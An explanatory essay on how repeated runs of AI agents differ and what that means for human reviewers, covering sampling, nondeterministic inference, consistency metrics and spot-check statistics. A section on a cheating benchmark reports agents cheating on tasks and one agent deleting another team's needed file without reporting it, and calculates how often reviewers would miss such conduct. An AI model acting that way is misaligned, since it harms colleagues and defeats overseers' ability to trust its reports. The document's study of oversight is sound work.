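# Behavioral consistency and human supervision of AI models

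## What a reviewer needs to predict, and why runs of the same model differ

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) works through a task using tools, such as those for looking up an order in a database, sending an email, or issuing a payment. Because agents make mistakes, many organizations have a person, the reviewer, check an agent's proposed actions before they take effect. An agent may act differently each time it gets the same task, and researchers disagree about how much that matters to the reviewer.

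Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests, and a reviewer approves or rejects what it proposes. A customer wants a refund for a jacket that arrived nine days late. The shop tests the agent on this request in five runs, or complete attempts at the task, each starting from scratch. The agent grants the refund in three runs and refuses it in two. If the shop's policy allows only one right answer, the agent gets this request wrong roughly 40% of the time when that answer is to grant the refund, or 60% when it is to refuse. In ordinary use, the reviewer would see only one run, and a wrong proposal may read as smoothly as a right one.

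Researchers test agents on work much like the fictional shop's. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task, partly on a simulated airline service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. They list inconsistent approvals and denials among the things that erode users' trust, but this is an assumption, because they measured only agents.

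A reviewer can accept a proposal, check it, correct it, or stop the agent. Checking 200 proposals a day at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, so the reviewer has to choose which ones to check. With unlimited time, the reviewer could check them all and catch the bad runs however erratically they came. Suppose a check costs £3 of the reviewer's time and a wrong decision costs the shop £60. If a check reliably catches the error, it pays for itself whenever the chance of an error is above 3/60, or 5%.

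The reviewer has to estimate that chance from a mental model, a set of working beliefs about how the agent behaves and when it errs. The most useful part of a mental model is the error boundary, the line between the cases the agent gets right and the cases it gets wrong. A reviewer who knows only that the agent errs on 4% of all requests will check nothing, but one who knows that most of those errors fall on late deliveries will check every late delivery and approve the rest unchecked. Reviewer calibration is the match between how much a reviewer trusts the agent on a case and how often the agent is right on such cases. Good calibration lets a reviewer accomplish a lot in a few hours of checking. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, warn that a user who does not understand an agent's limits, and cannot verify its actions, may give it tasks it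 cannot do.

People disagree about how run-to-run variance affects a reviewer's mental model of an agent. One view is that supervision requires consistency, because a reviewer cannot learn the behavior of an agent that treats the same request differently from run to run. Another is that errors need only be learnable, so a reviewer can supervise an erratic agent well enough by knowing which cases it is erratic on. A third is that variation can help reviewers, since differing answers give them options to choose from and suggest where the model is less reliable.

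Bansal and colleagues come closest to the precondition claim when they write that stochastic behavior can make it harder for a user to form an accurate mental model. Their example is a charting agent that, given the same request twice, may use a different plotting library, or fetch the data from a live service once and generate it from memory the next time. They also grant that variety is welcome when the user wants options. Rabanser and colleagues lean toward learnability, preferring a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but without warning. Bansal and colleagues argue from the research literature and their own experience building agents, while Rabanser and colleagues take their principle from aviation and nuclear engineering. Neither group tested its claim on reviewers.

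### Sampling and temperature

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. For scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

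where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that stretches or shrinks the gaps between scores. With three candidate tokens whose scores are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out like this (rounded, so the rows need not add up to exactly 100):

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0 (limit) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

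At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding. Another common setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives the example of tokens A, B and C with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-p at 0.5, the software draws only from A and B.

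It is tempting to conclude that the shop should set the temperature to zero and be done. Suppose, simplifying a great deal, that the refund decision came down to a single token, with "approve" at 60% and "refuse" at 40% when the temperature is 1. Dividing the scores by $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$. So odds of 1.5 to 1 become 2.25 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5, which is a 69% chance of approval, and at zero the agent approves every time. The agent is now steadier, but it is no better informed. If the policy called for a refusal, an agent that used to be wrong on this request 60% of the time is now always wrong. (Real agents usually write a good deal of reasoning before they decide, so the draw that settles the matter may come hundreds of tokens earlier, in some innocent-looking choice of phrase.)

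Google is phasing out the temperature setting. Its *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on hard reasoning tasks. In 2026, with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google's servers began ignoring temperature and top-p, and future models will return an error if a request includes them. To make output more deterministic, Google suggests writing explicit rules into the system instruction, the text a developer puts ahead of every request. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* adds two other controls, the level of thinking and a response schema. A schema can force the refund agent to answer with one of two words, but it does not determine which one.

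Other companies' models also restrict these parameters. According to OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores them. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user posted an error message showing that GPT-5 nano accepts only the default temperature of 1, though another found that a chat version of GPT-5 still accepted other values. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but had to leave the reasoning models at their providers' defaults.

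### Why temperature zero still varies

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so identical input should give identical output, but in practice it often doesn't. Horace He traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025).

The differences between runs begin with how computers round. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. The rounding error depends on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Horace He shuffled a list of eight small numbers 10,000 times, summed it each time, and got 102 different totals. A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for every token.

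He showed that, for language models, the order of addition changes from one run to the next mainly because the batch size changes. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each long sum can stay on one core of the graphics chip. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts afterwards. This changes the order of addition and therefore slightly changes the result. The usual explanation, that the chip works on many things in parallel and adds up the pieces in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong for language models. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives the same bits every time. The server is deterministic, since the same set of requests always gives the same outputs, but it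 doesn't appear so to a user who cannot see the other requests.

To see how much this matters, Horace He sampled 1,000 completions at temperature zero from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, using the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

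Both of those are true, so a reviewer checking facts would not have objected to that particular split. But sometimes the answer itself changes. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running a standard engine with greedy decoding, and 33 of 1,319 answers (2.5%) changed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that models that reason at length are more susceptible, because a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

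To fix this, He rewrote the kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, to be batch-invariant, meaning that the order of addition for one request never depends on the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical, but the new kernels were slower. A test job of 1,000 short outputs on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after He improved one of the kernels.

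The two main open-source serving engines quickly adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on He's kernels. vLLM has a similar mode, still in beta in late 2026, which an operator switches on with a single setting. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, gives an example of deterministic output at a temperature of 0.7, with the random seed fixed at 42. An operator can use sampling and still get exact repetition because the "random" draws come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed.

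Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested these deterministic modes by comparing raw scores bit for bit while varying the batch, the way the engine split up the prompt, and its reuse of stored results. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. SGLang's did too with one attention kernel, but with another it matched only 3 of 384 pairs in a test that compared writing a text token by token with reading the same text in bulk. On Gemma 3 4B, every deterministic configuration of either engine showed mismatches in every kind of test. The Gemma result is less serious than it sounds, because vLLM's list of validated models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3, and a difference in the last bit of a score usually doesn't change the chosen token. Still, switching the mode on may not be enough to guarantee identical results.

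The modes are also slow, although that is changing fast. Xin and colleagues measured the time per output token on two larger models and found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as the standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. *CoRun* (2026) reports a loss in serving throughput of up to 74% and argues that determinism doesn't require full batch invariance. The system that Xin and colleagues built keeps the fast kernels and holds constant only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. It ran at 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard latency. If that result holds on other machines, anyone who serves an open-weight model on their own hardware will soon be able to get exact repetition with very little slowdown. Customers who rent a closed model over the internet depend on the provider for this, because the provider picks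 the kernels.

### How small differences grow in an agent

Unlike a chatbot answer, which is one piece of text, an agent's run consists of dozens of steps, and each step's result becomes input to the next. Once two runs differ at one step, their later steps have different inputs, and there is no particular reason for the runs to converge again.

Suppose that at every step there is a chance $d$ that two runs which have matched so far take different actions. The chance that they are still identical after $n$ steps is

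$$(1-d)^n$$

With $d$ at 2% and 50 steps, this is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, so nearly two in three pairs of runs will have diverged somewhere. At 200 steps, the chance that two runs still match falls below 2%. For 50 steps, it is 78% if $d$ is 0.5% and 8% if $d$ is 5%. The 2% is an illustration, not a measurement, and $d$ surely varies from step to step, since an agent probably has long stretches where the next action is obvious and a few places where it could go either way. But the chance of divergence still compounds, which explains why a model that seems steady in conversation can look erratic in a long task.

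Agents also vary because their surroundings change, partly in response to their own actions. Bansal and colleagues point out that this can make an agent act differently from run to run even if its model is perfectly deterministic. For example, a search may return results in a new order, or a web page may have a new banner. Batch-invariant kernels can't prevent this variation because they guarantee the same output only when the input is the same.

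Two runs can take different steps and still end the same way. The refund agent might read the policy before the order record in one run and after it in the next, and propose the same refund both times. Rabanser and colleagues measured this across their 15 models and found that agents tend to be more consistent in the kinds of action they take than in the sequence. Whether the sequence matters depends on how the reviewer works. A reviewer who looks only at the final proposal may never notice a change, but one who reads the log and has learned to worry when the agent skips the order record loses that cue if the agent looks things up in a different sequence every time. Rabanser and colleagues note that varying sequences also make compliance audits harder.

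### Determinism, consistency and predictability

People often use these three words interchangeably, which causes much of the disagreement about supervision.

Determinism means that the machinery always gives identical output for identical input. Qin and colleagues define it exactly for language models. If the model's weights, the number formats and everything else about the platform that affects values are fixed, any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state must produce the same scores, bit for bit, and the same tokens at every position that both reach. The definition deliberately leaves out correctness, so a system can satisfy it and still compute the wrong thing every time.

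Behavioral consistency is a matter of degree. Outcome consistency is how close repeated runs of a task come to all succeeding or all failing. Rabanser and colleagues give each task a score of $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of its runs that succeed, and average the scores over all tasks. A task whose runs split evenly scores 0.

The jacket request, where three runs went one way and two the other, scores $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$, barely above the minimum. A four-to-one split would score 0.36. Five out of five and zero out of five both score 1, so an agent that wrongly refuses the customer every time is perfectly consistent. Trajectory consistency is the degree to which runs take the same actions in the same order. Rabanser and colleagues score it in two parts. One compares how often each kind of action occurs, and the other counts the edits needed to turn one run's sequence into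 another's.

Predictability belongs to a pair, the system and the person watching it. It is how well a reviewer can forecast what the system will do, or whether it will be right. (Rabanser and colleagues use the word differently, for whether an agent's own stated confidence matches its record, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. A reviewer could certainly use such a number, but could also learn to predict an agent that never gives one.)

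The refund agent could be fully deterministic and still be unpredictable to its reviewer. It might grant a request when the customer writes "cancel my subscription" and refuse when the customer writes "end my plan", a pair of phrases Rabanser and colleagues use to illustrate how sensitive agents can be to wording. The same message would always get the same decision, but the reviewer hardly ever sees the same message twice, so the decisions would look random. Fixing the random seed has the same weakness, because it makes the decision repeatable only for an identical message, and moving a comma can still reverse it.

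If the agent is no longer deterministic and words its explanation differently in every run, but always reaches the same decision, few reviewers would ask for more consistency. The agent might instead split three to two on late deliveries and be right on everything else. Its outcome consistency on late deliveries would then be very poor, and the reviewer could not predict the next decision about one. But a reviewer who had seen enough of them to notice the pattern would know exactly which proposals to open.

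## What theory says a reviewer can learn about a system that varies

The refund agent that split three to two on late deliveries was fairly easy to supervise because its errors were confined to that one kind of request. If the same number of errors fell at random across all requests, the reviewer would have no pattern to find. Two hypothetical agents illustrate the difference. Agent A always succeeds on a fixed 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while agent B has a 60% chance of success on every task, independently on each run. Both would score 60% on a test that reports average success.

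### Variation between tasks and within them

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The variance of the outcome, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both agents. If $p_i$ is an agent's success rate on task $i$, and $\bar p$ is its average over all tasks, the variance splits like this:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

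The term $\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$ is the variation between tasks, which is large when the agent is much better at some tasks than at others. The other term is the variation within tasks, which remains when the same task is run repeatedly. Real agents presumably have both, so the table includes a mixed agent, C.

| Agent | Success rate by task | Between tasks | Within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% on 60% of tasks, 0% on the rest | 0.24 | 0 |
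| B | 60% on every task | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 90% on half the tasks, 30% on the other half | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The within-task part sets a floor under the reviewer's forecasts. Suppose the reviewer looks at each task before the run and gives a probability that the agent will succeed. The best possible forecast for task $i$ is $p_i$ itself, and the average squared error of those forecasts is exactly $\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$. A reviewer could watch B for ten years and never get below 0.24, whereas perfect knowledge of A would bring the error to zero. (The outcome-consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use is the same quantity on another scale, with A at 1 and B at 0.04.)

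That floor applies to forecasts made from the task alone. A reviewer who reads the log may still spot a bad run from a cue such as a skipped order record.

### What checking catches

Suppose each agent handles the shop's 200 requests a day, and checking a request always catches any error in it. Once the reviewer knows A's weak spots, checking 80 requests (40%) catches every error. For B, the reviewer can do no better than pick 80 at random. The other 120 go unchecked, and 40% of those are wrong, which leaves 48 errors a day, or 24% of all requests.

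At £3 a check and £60 an error, a check pays for itself once the chance of error reaches 5%. B has a 40% chance of error on every request, so the reviewer should check all 200 instead. This costs £600 a day, against £240 for A. The reviewer can supervise B, but can't save any work by learning about it.

The difference grows as agents improve. If A and B err on 4% of requests instead of 40%, a reviewer who knows where A fails can catch every error with eight checks a day, for £24. B has a 4% chance of error on every request, which is just under the threshold for checking, so the cheapest policy is to check nothing and accept eight errors a day, at a cost of £480. B now costs twenty times as much as A, up from two and a half times, though the two agents are still equally accurate.

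A's advantage depends entirely on the reviewer knowing where it fails. A reviewer who doesn't know this about the original A, and checks a random 40% of its work, leaves errors in 24% of tasks, the same as with B.

### What a second run reveals

B also has an advantage, because rerunning it can expose its errors. If a reviewer runs B twice on the same request, the chance that one run succeeds and the other fails is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. If the request has a yes-or-no answer, two different answers mean that one of them is wrong. A repeats its errors every time, so a reviewer learns nothing by rerunning it.

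In general, two runs disagree at a rate of exactly twice the within-task variance. Reruns can therefore expose the errors that a reviewer cannot learn to foresee, but not errors that recur every time. This makes it hard to settle in the abstract whether consistency is a precondition for supervision, since making an agent more consistent helps a reviewer predict its errors but takes away reruns as a way to expose them.

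How useful the disagreements are depends on how good the agent is. Suppose the reviewer runs B twice on everything, checks the 48% of tasks where the runs disagree, and approves the rest. Both runs fail on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of tasks, and those errors go through. Checking a random 48% would have let through 21%, so the second run has bought only a modest improvement. But if B succeeded 90% of the time, the runs would disagree on 18% of tasks and both fail on just 1%, whereas checking a random 18% would leave errors in about 8%. (A majority vote over several runs also repairs some of B's errors and none of A's.)

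These figures assume independent runs, but runs of a real model share weights and training, and often fail on the same tasks. For example, the two runs of mixed agent C disagree on 30% of tasks overall, but on the agent's weak half both runs fail 49% of the time. A reviewer who took agreement as a sign of safety would approve faulty work on nearly half of those tasks.

### Behavior that few runs show

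Besides ordinary errors, a reviewer may need to know whether an agent ever does something much worse, such as cheating. If it cheats in a share $p$ of its runs, one run is clean with probability $1-p$. Two independent runs are both clean with probability $(1-p)^2$, and the chance that a reviewer who watches $n$ runs never sees the behavior is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Some real values of $p$ come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several software teams use. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed and finished without filing a report.

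Gray Swan's cheating rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A Ukrainian news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last two columns below apply the formula to these rates.

| Model | Cheating rate | Chance of seeing none in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
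|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 85% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 43% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 19% | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 2% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | practically 0% | 4 |

A reviewer who watches 20 runs of an agent that cheats 4.1% of the time has a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Twenty clean runs are weak evidence that an agent doesn't cheat, since even one that cheats in 14% of its runs has about a 5% chance of producing them. The table also overstates how much a reviewer would catch, because its figures are correct only if the reviewer recognizes cheating on sight. The agent in the build cache did free up the space, so a reviewer who looked only for that would have passed it. If the reviewer notices half of the cheating, the 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong rises to 66%.

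These rates are averages that mix variation between scenarios with variation between runs. Gray Swan takes the share of runs in which an agent cheated and averages it over 25 scenarios. An average of about 4% could come from an agent that cheats in one run in 25 in every scenario, which would make it similar to B. It could also come from an agent that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, which would make it similar to A.

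The 43% holds for either agent if the reviewer watches each run in a freshly drawn scenario. But most reviewers see the same few kinds of work every day. Suppose one of them watches 20 runs of a single scenario, drawn at random from the 25. The chance of seeing no cheating is still about 43% if the agent cheats evenly across scenarios, but 96% if it does all its cheating in one scenario. If the reviewer drew that scenario, the first run would show the cheating, and the shop could keep the agent away from that kind of job.

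A reviewer can use repeated runs, but not an average, to distinguish these agents. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of its scenarios five times. An agent whose cheating is concentrated would cheat in all five runs of a few variants. An agent that cheats evenly would not cheat at all in roughly 81% of variants, and would hardly ever cheat more than twice in the same one.

### Why a deterministic model can be hard to predict

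A reviewer who knows A's weak spots can save a lot of work, but finding them may take a long time. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, uses a mathematical model to work out how long. He wants to explain why an AI can be excellent on one request and confidently wrong on another that looks almost the same.

Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer changes along the line as a Brownian motion, a jagged random path on which the answers to two tasks differ by an amount whose variance equals the distance between them. The AI has the right answer at scattered "knowledge points" and fills in the rest by drawing straight lines from one to the next. For a task $x$ between neighboring knowledge points $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$, the expected squared error is

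$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-x_i)(x_{i+1}-x)}{x_{i+1}-x_i}$$

The error is zero at the knowledge points and largest halfway between them. In a gap of length 8, it reaches 4 × 4 / 8 = 2 in the middle, but one unit from either end it is 1 × 7 / 8, or about 0.9. In a gap of length 2, it never exceeds 0.5. The average error over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures uncertainty about the truth, given what the AI has to work with, and not variation between runs. The AI in the model always gives the same answer to the same task, because a straight line between two fixed points has only one value at $x$. All of its unevenness is across tasks, which makes it hard to predict even though it is deterministic, like the refund agent that reacted to a customer's phrasing.

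Gans illustrates the consequences with a bridge. Pylons represent the knowledge points, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. The bridge alternates spans of 2 and 8 meters, so an engineer who averages the spans gets 5 meters. But a person walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Someone whose safety limit is 6 meters would wrongly accept the bridge based on the engineer's figure. When Gans scatters the knowledge points at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap.

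Testing a model with one question per gap repeats the engineer's mistake. Adding knowledge points everywhere makes the errors smaller but leaves them just as unevenly distributed. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 meters, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the long ones.

The same AI is worth more to a user who knows where the pylons are. In the model, using the AI on task $x$ is worth $1 - \sigma^2(x)/q$, where $q$ is the error the user can tolerate, and declining to use it is worth 0. A limit of 6 meters corresponds to $q = 1$. With $q = 1$, a user who can't see the pylons and relies on the AI for everything loses 0.13 per task on average. A user who can tell short spans from long ones, and uses only the short ones, gains 0.13. A user who knows the exact position can also use about the first 1.2 meters at each end of the long spans, and gains 0.24. For the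 shop's reviewer, declining to rely on the agent would mean opening the proposal and checking it.

### How fast a reviewer can learn the weak spots

Gans then supposes that the user has to discover the reliability map by trying tasks and verifying the results. The user starts from the belief that similar tasks have similar reliability, which Gans represents with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical tool for estimating an unknown curve from scattered measurements. At each step, the user tests the task they are least sure about. Let $m_t$ be the uncertainty that remains, after $t$ tests, about the least understood task. Gans proves that

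$$m_t \le \frac{4\sigma_n^2\,\gamma_t}{t-t_0}$$

where $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise in each test result, $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ tests could provide about the map, and $t_0$ is the number of tests it takes for $m_t$ to fall to the level of the noise.

Gans calls this a "speed limit on mastery", a slightly odd name, because the inequality caps the remaining uncertainty. It therefore guarantees that a diligent tester learns at least this fast, but doesn't prove that nobody could learn faster. Still, the way the guarantee weakens gives a good idea of what makes learning slow, and it depends mainly on the number of independent ways in which tasks can differ. Under one common assumption about how smoothly reliability varies (a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2), and ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting the bound to a tenth takes about 22 times as many tests if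 tasks differ along one dimension and about 22,000 times as many if they differ along ten. He thinks this explains why people quickly find reliable ways to use AI in narrow, templated work and struggle to do so in open-ended work. The refund desk is probably closer to the narrow end.

Run-to-run variance is part of the noise term $\sigma_n^2$. Gans attributes this noise to differences among tasks within one template, imperfect evaluation, and organizations' reliance on spot checks, and doesn't mention sampling. But an agent that succeeds on a request today and fails on it tomorrow adds the same kind of noise. One verified run is enough to learn how A performs on a task. A single run of B is a success or a failure, with a variance of 0.24 around the true success rate, so it takes about 96 runs to bring the standard error down to five percentage points.

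The mixed agent C is the more realistic case. Suppose a reviewer knows that C succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks (the strong half) and 30% of the time on the other half (the weak half), and wants to know which half a certain kind of request belongs to. After one success, the chance that it belongs to the strong half is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. If the next two runs bring a failure and another success, the chance drops to about 56%, close to the 50% the reviewer started with. Variation within tasks therefore makes it slower to learn which tasks C does well. This is the best theoretical support for the view that supervision needs consistency, but it doesn't show that consistency is a precondition, since enough checks will average out the noise.

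Learning can also stall for reasons unrelated to noise. In Gans's model, cautious users get feedback only from the tasks they give to the AI, so they may keep avoiding some that a newer version handles well. A reviewer gets results mainly from the proposals they open, so they learn very little about a category they approve unchecked. Gans assumes that each new version is at least as good as the old one on every task, so users with outdated beliefs about the AI miss some of its benefits but are safe. If an update makes the refund agent worse on a category that the reviewer stopped checking months ago, outdated beliefs are dangerous. But unlike Gans's users, who can't risk trying tasks where failure would be serious, a reviewer who sees proposals before they take effect can examine the agent's riskiest work without suffering the consequences.

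### Predicting the result without predicting the actions

A weak chess player facing the former world champion Garry Kasparov can't predict his moves, but can be quite sure that Kasparov will win. *Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses this example to distinguish unpredictable actions from unpredictable outcomes. Anyone who could predict every one of Kasparov's moves would have to play at least as well as he does. So observers will inevitably find some of a more capable agent's actions unpredictable, but this doesn't prevent them from predicting the result.

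Yudkowsky also imagines assigning a probability to each move that Kasparov might make in any position, then having a computer play by drawing moves at random with those probabilities. His forecast of the next move is exactly the same whether he faces Kasparov or the computer. Yet he would lose badly to Kasparov and easily beat the computer, because the computer occasionally makes a terrible move. A move that surprises him is probably a blunder if the computer made it, but if Kasparov made it, Kasparov has probably seen something he missed.

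*Belief in Intelligence*, another of Yudkowsky's essays from 2008, has an example closer to everyday work. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. A reader who commented on *Belief in Intelligence* found nothing mysterious in this, because a thermostat does the same. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the temperature will be 20°C. In that reader's view, steady results from varying actions are a sign that something inside is steering toward the result. (Another reader objected that a pinball also ends up in the hole by an unpredictable path, and nobody credits gravity with genius.)

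If the argument carries over to AI agents, a reviewer needn't mind that the refund agent takes a different route every time, as long as it reliably reaches the intended result. But the forecast about the airport depends on knowing that the friend wants Yudkowsky to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. The Gray Swan results give a reason to doubt the first of these for AI agents, since an agent that cheats is pursuing a different goal, at least in that run. A reviewer can establish competence only from a record like the one Kasparov had, and B's record is that it reaches the intended result 60% of the time.

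Even if all the conditions hold, the argument may not help a reviewer who must approve individual actions. Suppose Yudkowsky could veto each of Kasparov's moves before it is played, and Kasparov chooses a startling queen sacrifice. The move is probably brilliant coming from Kasparov and would probably be a blunder coming from the randomizing computer, but Yudkowsky gave it the same low probability in both cases, so he can't use his surprise to tell which it is. If he vetoes every move he wouldn't have made himself, Kasparov will play no better than he would, and if he approves every move because he trusts Kasparov, he is no longer reviewing them.

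Chess exaggerates the difficulty, because a weak player often can't judge a strong move even after seeing it. Many decisions at work are easier to judge than to predict. The reviewer at the refund desk may not know whether the agent will propose a refund for the late jacket, but can check the proposal against the policy in five minutes. Predicting the agent mostly helps the reviewer choose which proposals to check.

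The reviewer can also change what needs approval. The agent can read the policy and the customer's record in either order without approval, and the reviewer can wait until it is about to pay out the money. This works as long as the earlier steps do no harm of their own, or the shop can undo them. It fails in the case of the build cache. A forecast that the agent would free up space would have been correct, but the harm came from which file it deleted, and only someone reviewing the deletion beforehand could have prevented it.

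## How much agents vary when the same task is repeated

Real agents fall somewhere between agent A, which fails on the same tasks every time, and agent B, which could fail on any task. Researchers find out where by giving an agent the same task several times and comparing the runs.

The broadest of these studies is by Rabanser and colleagues, and its final version appeared in mid-2026. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero wherever the provider allowed it. The airline service desk comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They also used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning.

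### How often the result changes

Their outcome-consistency score averages $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. That share is only an estimate of the agent's true success rate on the task, and the error in it raises the average score, so agents look more consistent than they are. Agent B, with its 60% chance on every task, has a true score of 0.04. But in five runs of B, about 9% of tasks have the same outcome every time by chance and score 1, another 34% split four to one and score 0.36, and the rest split three to two and score 0.04. The average is about 0.23. In general, an agent with a true score of $c$ will score $c + (1-c)/K$ on average over $K$ runs, so with five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would average 0.2 even though its true score is 0.

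Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's public dashboard, gives the 15 agents scores between 0.55 and 0.87. Subtracting the effect of the small number of runs leaves a range of roughly 0.44 to 0.84. In more familiar terms, two runs of the same task end differently about 8% of the time for the steadiest agent and 28% of the time for the least steady, compared with 48% for B. (The scores in the preprint were lower because of a mistake in the formula, which gave a zero to every task whose runs weren't unanimous. A four-to-one split counted as no better than three to two.)

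The four most accurate agents on the dashboard, which succeed on 75% to 80% of tasks, have outcome consistency scores of 0.81 to 0.87. The least accurate agent succeeds on 17% of tasks but still scores 0.80, because failing the same task on every attempt also counts as consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues find that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways of approaching a task, so its runs can differ more, but they didn't test this. A weak model can also score high on outcome consistency by reliably failing, which could explain the small models' scores. As GAIA's questions got harder, some models became steadily more consistent and others steadily less.

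Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from 2026, were more accurate than their predecessors, but Princeton researchers found that their overall reliability scores on GAIA were no better. The score combines consistency, robustness, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its record.

### At least one success, or all of them

Many benchmarks describe the same variation with two other numbers. The first, pass@k, is the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. Its counterpart, pass^k, is the share on which all $k$ runs succeed. For a task with success rate $p$, the chances are

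$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

The three imaginary agents all succeed 60% of the time, but five runs separate them:

| Agent | One run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fixed failures) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (60% on every task) | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| C (90% on half, 30% on half) | 60% | 92% | 30% |

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends reporting both, as an optimistic and a pessimistic bound on what an agent can do. Which one matters depends on whether someone can choose among several attempts. A programmer with good automatic tests can run an agent five times and keep whichever attempt passes, so pass@5 is the relevant figure. At the refund desk, every customer receives the result of a single run and the shop wants all of them to be right, so the pessimistic bound is more relevant.

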